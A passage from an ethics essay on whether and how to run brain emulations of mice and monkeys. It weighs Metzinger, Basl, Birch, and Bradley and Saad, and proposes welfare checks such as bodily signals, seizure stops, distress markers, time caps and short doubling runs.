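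He also lists four things that any system needs to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and have bad states that form part of that model. It must also be unable to recognise the model as a model, so that the badness seems real and its own. He doesn't claim that the four together are enough. If each is necessary, an emulation too damaged to have a coherent self-model can't suffer. But he also describes the unexpected breakdown of a self-model as a sign of suffering. Repairing such an emulation might therefore give it a self-model that keeps breaking down.

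*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument for a moratorium unsound as it stands and based on a category error. If the error is to expect machines to suffer as living things do, the objection is weaker for emulations, because they copy the brains of animals that most people already think can suffer.

Chomanski objects on more practical grounds that outlawing emulations would sacrifice their benefits and might leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market. This worry is serious for mice, because a mouse emulation might need only a modest cluster of computers. A ban on knowingly risking consciousness is also very broad. Someone can always assign a small chance of consciousness to a slice of simulated cortex, so the ban could stop the safest experiments along with the worst. Metzinger himself accepts that the research needed to prevent artificial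 suffering may produce the first case of it.

One hope is that designers could eventually build conscious machines that don't identify with their bad states. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could keep the useful function of pain without the suffering. People who build emulations have less freedom to try this than other designers, because the more they redesign a mouse's brain, the less it remains a copy of one.

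### Oversight, monitoring and proportion

The philosopher John Basl favours milder measures than a ban. He points out that research on artificial consciousness, unlike research on animals, has no oversight to protect its subjects. Without oversight and training, he writes in a passage that Chomanski quotes, "researchers are less likely to take the welfare of research subjects into account." This is plausible, and review would probably catch careless projects, but a review board can't catch a fault that the engineers can't detect.

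Bradley and Saad argue for a strong presumption against creating emulations like Emma, and for delay until developers have resolved the ethical problems. They extend moral consideration to any system with a non-negligible chance of having interests. They also assume that taking an undue moral risk can be wrong even if no harm results. By that standard, running an awake, unmonitored mouse emulation could be wrong even if it turned out to have felt nothing. They see an advantage in discussing this early, while emulations are still far off and nobody has an incentive to discount their interests. The difficulty with delay is that researchers may not be able to fully solve the problems concerning damaged emulations until they have run a few.

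The same two philosophers had earlier proposed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. Access uses a test based on the thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. A digital system passes if the laws of physics allow a normal human brain to be turned into it through a series of small steps, each replacing no more than a tenth of the brain and preserving its functions. If the experiences at the two ends of the series were very different, engineers could find the point where the experience changed and switch back and forth across it. The person's experience might flip between red and green, yet the person would notice nothing, because every function would stay the same. The philosophers find this implausible, so they conclude that any system that passes has experiences much like a human's. Developers could then monitor the system for the signs of suffering known from people and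 prevent it from entering those states.

They apply the test only to humans and leave other animals to later research. The test could probably be adapted to mice, since it would be as strange for a mouse as for a human to alternate between comfort and agony without any change in behavior.

Damage is a bigger problem for the strategy. A faulty copy functions differently from a healthy brain, so no series of steps that preserves every function can lead from one to the other. The strategy favours emulation over other routes to digital minds and would allow a finished emulation. But read strictly, it would forbid the faulty versions that engineers have to run first, unless those versions were too simple or too deeply anaesthetised to be serious candidates for consciousness.

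Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a more flexible approach in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be detailed enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. Precautions should be proportionate to those risks. They must be permissible in principle, adequate to reduce the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. He wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to make these judgements.

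A faithful mouse emulation would probably qualify as a sentience candidate in Birch's framework, but a badly damaged one might not, because nobody could identify its welfare risks. Birch would then treat it as an investigation priority, but the obvious way to investigate an emulation is to run it. Proportionality also leaves a lot to judgement, so two panels could reach opposite conclusions about the same run.

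Birch's approach still seems the best starting point because it can distinguish between runs. But for awake runs that fail basic checks, the proportionate response is to refuse, as Metzinger does. Those checks need to be specified.

### Seven reasons not to start a run

Any one of the faults in this table would rule out a run, even where the law allowed mouse emulations. Some of the conditions adapt existing rules or proposals, and others are inferences from living brains.

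| Do not run if | Basis | What to measure | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal systems are active without plausible bodily signals | Inference from hunger, breathing and blood pressure, combined with Birch's view of arousal | The input to each group of body-sensing nerves, and the response of the first neurons it reaches | A physiologist with access to the file |
| Nothing automatically stops seizure-like activity | Inference from epilepsy, with humane endpoints and the BrainEx stopping plan as precedents | Firing rate and synchrony in every region | An outside engineer with recordings of real seizures |
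| There is no validated marker of distress | Access, Monitor, Prevent for the monitoring, and inference for the standard of proof | How often the marker is right in living mice, and whether its wiring is intact in the emulation | A second laboratory |
| There is no cap on total simulated time | Inference from the arithmetic of restarts | Simulated seconds, added up over all runs and copies | An auditor with the computing bills |
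| The expected suffering is severe, long-lasting and beyond relief | Article 15 of the European directive | The nearest condition in a living mouse, its duration in simulated time, and whether relief works | The authority that approves animal projects |
| There is no plan for a damaged emulation | Article 17 of the directive, and Sandberg's question about deleting or storing emulations | Written stopping rules, a named person in charge, and a list of all copies | The laboratory's animal welfare committee |
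| A partial or anaesthetised model could answer the question | Article 4 of the directive, extended from animals to emulations | Whether a smaller model has answered similar questions correctly | A neuroscientist from outside the project |

Metzinger would distrust some of these checkers. He says the European Commission's expert group on AI, on which he served, removed artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw long-term risks as bad for marketing. This is one member's account, but it is a reason to prefer checks that don't depend on anyone's goodwill, such as reviewing computing bills.

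The condition on bodily signals should forbid waking an emulated brain that receives no signals from lungs, arteries or gut. Birch would treat a brain organoid as a sentience candidate once it had a working brainstem that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. A whole-brain emulation has a brainstem from the start, so the condition can't simply forbid arousal.

A physiologist can check most of this from the input settings without running the emulation. But a wiring error might disconnect a well-made simulated lung from the brain, so someone also has to confirm during an anaesthetised run that the first neurons on each pathway respond. The check shouldn't require a complete simulated body, because the minimal body described earlier may be enough for a short run. It should cover more than the brainstem's arousal neurons, because engineers could leave those neurons out and keep the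 cortex awake with extra excitatory input.

An automatic stop can fail by being too sensitive. Suppose that software checks 500 brain regions once every simulated second and wrongly detects a seizure in one check out of 10,000. A run of 30 seconds involves 15,000 checks, so the share of healthy runs that stop for no reason is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{15{,}000} \approx 0.78.$$

Engineers would soon switch off a monitor that ruined 78% of their good runs. With one false alarm in a million checks, that share falls to 1.5%, but making the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms may cause it to miss a small seizure in the amygdala. The outside engineer can test the monitor on recordings from mice with epilepsy, which puts no emulation at risk. The stop must also prevent the program from automatically reloading the same checkpoint, or the emulation could have the same seizure repeatedly.

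A reasonable standard for distress markers would require markers for pain, fear, hunger and breathlessness that work in living mice, and a check that the marked neurons still have their normal connections in the emulation. If the standard required only a pain marker validated in healthy mice, a terrified emulation could pass. Requiring validation in an emulation would rule out any first run, since the markers couldn't be validated without one, and would amount to Metzinger's ban with no end date.

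Even a good marker will miss some distress. In the half-year of debugging described earlier, with 52,000 runs and one in a hundred distressing, a marker that caught nine in ten distressing runs would still miss 52. Access, Monitor, Prevent describes a stricter rule as morally preferable, which is to allow only states that clearly indicate the absence of suffering. This rule would suit damaged emulations. Their pain neurons may be quiet only because the scan lost the inputs to them, whereas a less likely combination of faults would be needed to imitate a mouse sleeping peacefully, with normal breathing and normal activity throughout the brain.

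Linssen and Koene want legal and ethical standards for emulations to include a minimum set of standard tests for fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation's behaviour matches the original's across many skills. A frightened mouse can still run a maze, so a regulator who adopted these tests should add tests for distress.

Metzinger suggests counting the smallest moments of conscious suffering and trying to reduce their frequency, although he accepts that their intensity matters too. Nobody can yet count such moments in an emulation. A cap on simulated time is cruder, but simulated time is easy to measure. If a model runs at a tenth of real speed, 1,000 machine-hours can produce at most 100 hours of simulated life, so an auditor can check the laboratory's log against its computing bills. Chomanski suggests that secret emulation projects might be found through their energy use. This would work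 better for human emulations than for a mouse emulation that runs on a few processors.

The cap would work better if it limited the total time that a project's emulations spend awake without good evidence that they are calm. Counting every second equally would be too strict, because engineers would then have a reason to delete a contented emulation to save their allowance. The cap would also be too lax if it limited each run but not the number of copies.

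When a committee judges what suffering is "expected" under the condition taken from Article 15, it should ask what the emulation would probably feel if it could feel anything, as Sandberg's rule implies. Suppose the committee gives a mouse emulation a 5% chance of being sentient. Suffering of any kind is then unlikely, so a committee that asked only whether severe suffering was likely would approve everything. But a committee that asked what the emulation might conceivably feel would rule out every repair, because any damaged brain might conceivably be in agony.

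A plan for damaged emulations should specify who decides to stop a run, which faults the team will try to repair, and what happens to the copies. Requiring engineers to destroy everything at the first fault would be too strict, since every early emulation will have faults and the brain map would be expensive to replace. Engineers can delete a distressed running state and still keep the map. Storing the emulation until somebody finds a cure would be too lax with no named keeper or review date.

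Finally, a team can easily get around a rule against unnecessary whole-brain runs by posing a question that only a whole, awake brain can answer, such as "Does the whole brain work when awake?" The outside neuroscientist should ask what the team will do differently depending on the answer. If the team only wants to know whether the visual cortex responds to edges, an anaesthetised model will do. But the neuroscientist can also be too demanding, because anyone can claim that some smaller model might be enough. The neuroscientist should have to name that model and show that it has worked for a similar question.

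### Three mouse runs

These conditions apply very differently to three runs that might all come from the same mouse. The first uses a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and replaces its signals from the thalamus with random spikes. The second uses the whole brain, with enough drive to keep it awake but no body and no substitute for one. The third connects the whole brain to a simulated body in a warm, dark nest, after engineers have tested the body with simple control software in place of the brain.

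| Condition | Slab of cortex driven by noise | Awake whole brain without a body | Whole brain in a tested body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily signals | Does not apply | Fails | Passes if the signals reach the brain |
| Automatic stop | Cheap to add | Possible, but not enough | Essential |
| Distress marker | No known circuits for distress to monitor | Hard to trust, because fear and hunger can hide pain | Essential, with a wiring check |
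| Cap on time | Can be generous | No length is clearly safe | Tight at first |
| Severe, lasting suffering | Very unlikely | Plausible in a long run | Depends on the remaining damage |
| Plan for damage | Simple | Needed | Needed |
| Smaller or anaesthetised model | Already a partial model | Would usually do | Would not do for waking behaviour |
| Decision | Run | Do not run | Run briefly, then review |

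The slab is the easiest case. It has no brainstem, hunger neurons or amygdala, and the noise replaces signals from another part of the brain, not from an injured or suffocating body. So small a piece also seems unlikely to have the self-model that Metzinger thinks suffering requires. Someone who takes islands of awareness seriously may still give it a tiny chance of experiencing something, but would have little reason to think the experience would be bad. That judgement would not apply to a model of the whole cortex with enough drive to look awake, and even less to one with an amygdala.

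An emulation of an awake brain without a body is ruled out even if it has an excellent seizure monitor. Limiting the run to ten seconds would not solve the problem, because missing signals from the lungs and arteries affect a brain within seconds. Engineers could supply the minimal body's internal signals with very little computing, and the emulation would then no longer be bodiless. It is hard to think of a good reason to leave those signals out. A team studying disembodiment itself would need to omit them, but it could learn a good deal from an anaesthetised version first.

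Lacking a body is weak evidence that an emulation has no self that could suffer, so it does little to justify running one. Metzinger discusses dreams and out-of-body experiences in which people have no sense of a body but still identify with something. An emulation of an adult mouse would also have inherited the brain's map of the mouse's body.

The run with a body is the only one of the three in which an emulated mouse might have a decent life, but it is also the one in which the state of the brain matters most. Even in a perfect nest, a damaged thalamus could cause pain and an overactive amygdala could cause fear. The first attempt should therefore be made under simulated anaesthesia. If the bodily signals reach the brain and no region responds far too strongly, one second of waking activity may be justified, but an hour would not be.

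### What changes for a monkey

The slab raises no new problems if it comes from a monkey, and running an awake monkey brain without a body would be at least as bad as running a mouse's. The two species differ in the run with a body.

Metzinger distinguishes bodily suffering, such as that caused by a failure to keep the body's inner state stable, from suffering caused by frustrated long-term, abstract or social preferences. Mice probably suffer mostly in the first way. A monkey that has lost its companions seems to suffer in the second way too, so for monkeys the condition on bodily signals should also require company. A simulated pile of warm nestmates would not be enough. If the companion is another emulation, it must meet all the same conditions and be ready at the same time.

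Markers would also be harder to validate. Evidence from mice may not carry over, and collecting evidence from monkeys means causing pain or fear to animals that the law protects more strictly. Researchers would use few monkeys, so they would learn less about how often a marker fails. More could go wrong in the emulation itself, because a rhesus macaque has roughly six billion neurons, about 90 times as many as a mouse. If software missed neurons at the rate reported for mouse cortex, a map of the macaque's brain would lack around 25 million.

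The limit on time would also need to change. For a mouse, it mainly restricts how many seconds of bad experience the animal has. For a monkey that had lived for months and formed attachments, it should also restrict how often engineers may restore the animal to an earlier saved state. The plan for damage should commit someone to caring for the monkey for years. A laboratory that couldn't afford such care should not let a monkey emulation live long enough to need it.

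Together, these demands would probably rule out awake monkey emulations until several laboratories had kept emulated mice calm for long periods. That could delay research that might spare living monkeys, which would be a real loss. But researchers could still use partial and anaesthetised monkey models, and a team that had never kept an emulated mouse comfortable would have little reason to expect success with a monkey.

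### Body before arousal, short runs before long ones

At the Foresight Institute workshop, one group won a small grant for a plan to find the simplest useful set of neurons, emulate it, measure how good the emulation was, fix any problems, and then scale up. This sequence is sensible for accuracy, but engineers would have to add a welfare check before each increase in size or wakefulness.

Researchers could start with isolated circuits and slabs while a separate team built the body. They would next connect the whole brain to the body under anaesthesia and check that signals passed both ways. They would lighten the anaesthetic only after this check, changing one thing at a time so they could tell which change caused a problem. They would run parallel copies last.

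The first waking run could last one second, and each successful run could be followed by one twice as long. If a fault makes the amygdala fire continuously after 12 seconds, the eight-second run ends before this happens, and the 16-second run exposes the emulation to at most four seconds of fear, even if the automatic stop fails. A standard 30-second run would have exposed it to 18. As long as the fault appears at the same point in each run, doubling keeps the distress from lasting longer than the calm period before it.

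This takes little computing. Thirteen runs, doubling in length from one second to 4,096 seconds, add up to about two and a quarter hours of simulated life. At a tenth of real speed, they would need about 23 hours on one machine. Each repair would send the team back to short runs, so the total would be higher, but software could do most of the repetition.

Waiting for a body would be a much greater burden. A finished brain model might sit unused for months or years, and the programme's recordings might not match the emulation's new surroundings. If researchers recorded the original mouse while it watched a screen with its head clamped, they can't directly compare that activity with that of an emulation resting in a nest. They would also have to record the mouse at rest, perhaps with a miniature microscope that lets it move freely, before killing it for the scan.

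A less careful competitor could skip these precautions and announce a working mouse emulation first. Funders and journals could reduce that advantage by refusing to support or publish whole-brain runs without a log and an outside check, but they would have no power over a private company that wanted neither grants nor publications.

The conditions could also harm living mice, because researchers have to hurt or frighten some of them to validate the markers. Suppose that a project makes 52,000 runs of 30 seconds, that one in a hundred would be distressing throughout if the emulation were sentient, and that the chance of sentience is 5%. The expected distress is then

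$$52{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 30\ \text{s} = 780\ \text{s},$$

or 13 minutes. If validating the markers took 80 living mice, they would probably suffer more than that between them, and for one small project the condition would do more harm than good. With 100 copies of every run, the expected distress rises to almost 22 hours, and one set of markers could serve every laboratory that emulates mice. Researchers should therefore begin with data from existing pain experiments, share whatever they add, and keep small projects to anaesthetised or partial models that don't need the markers at all.
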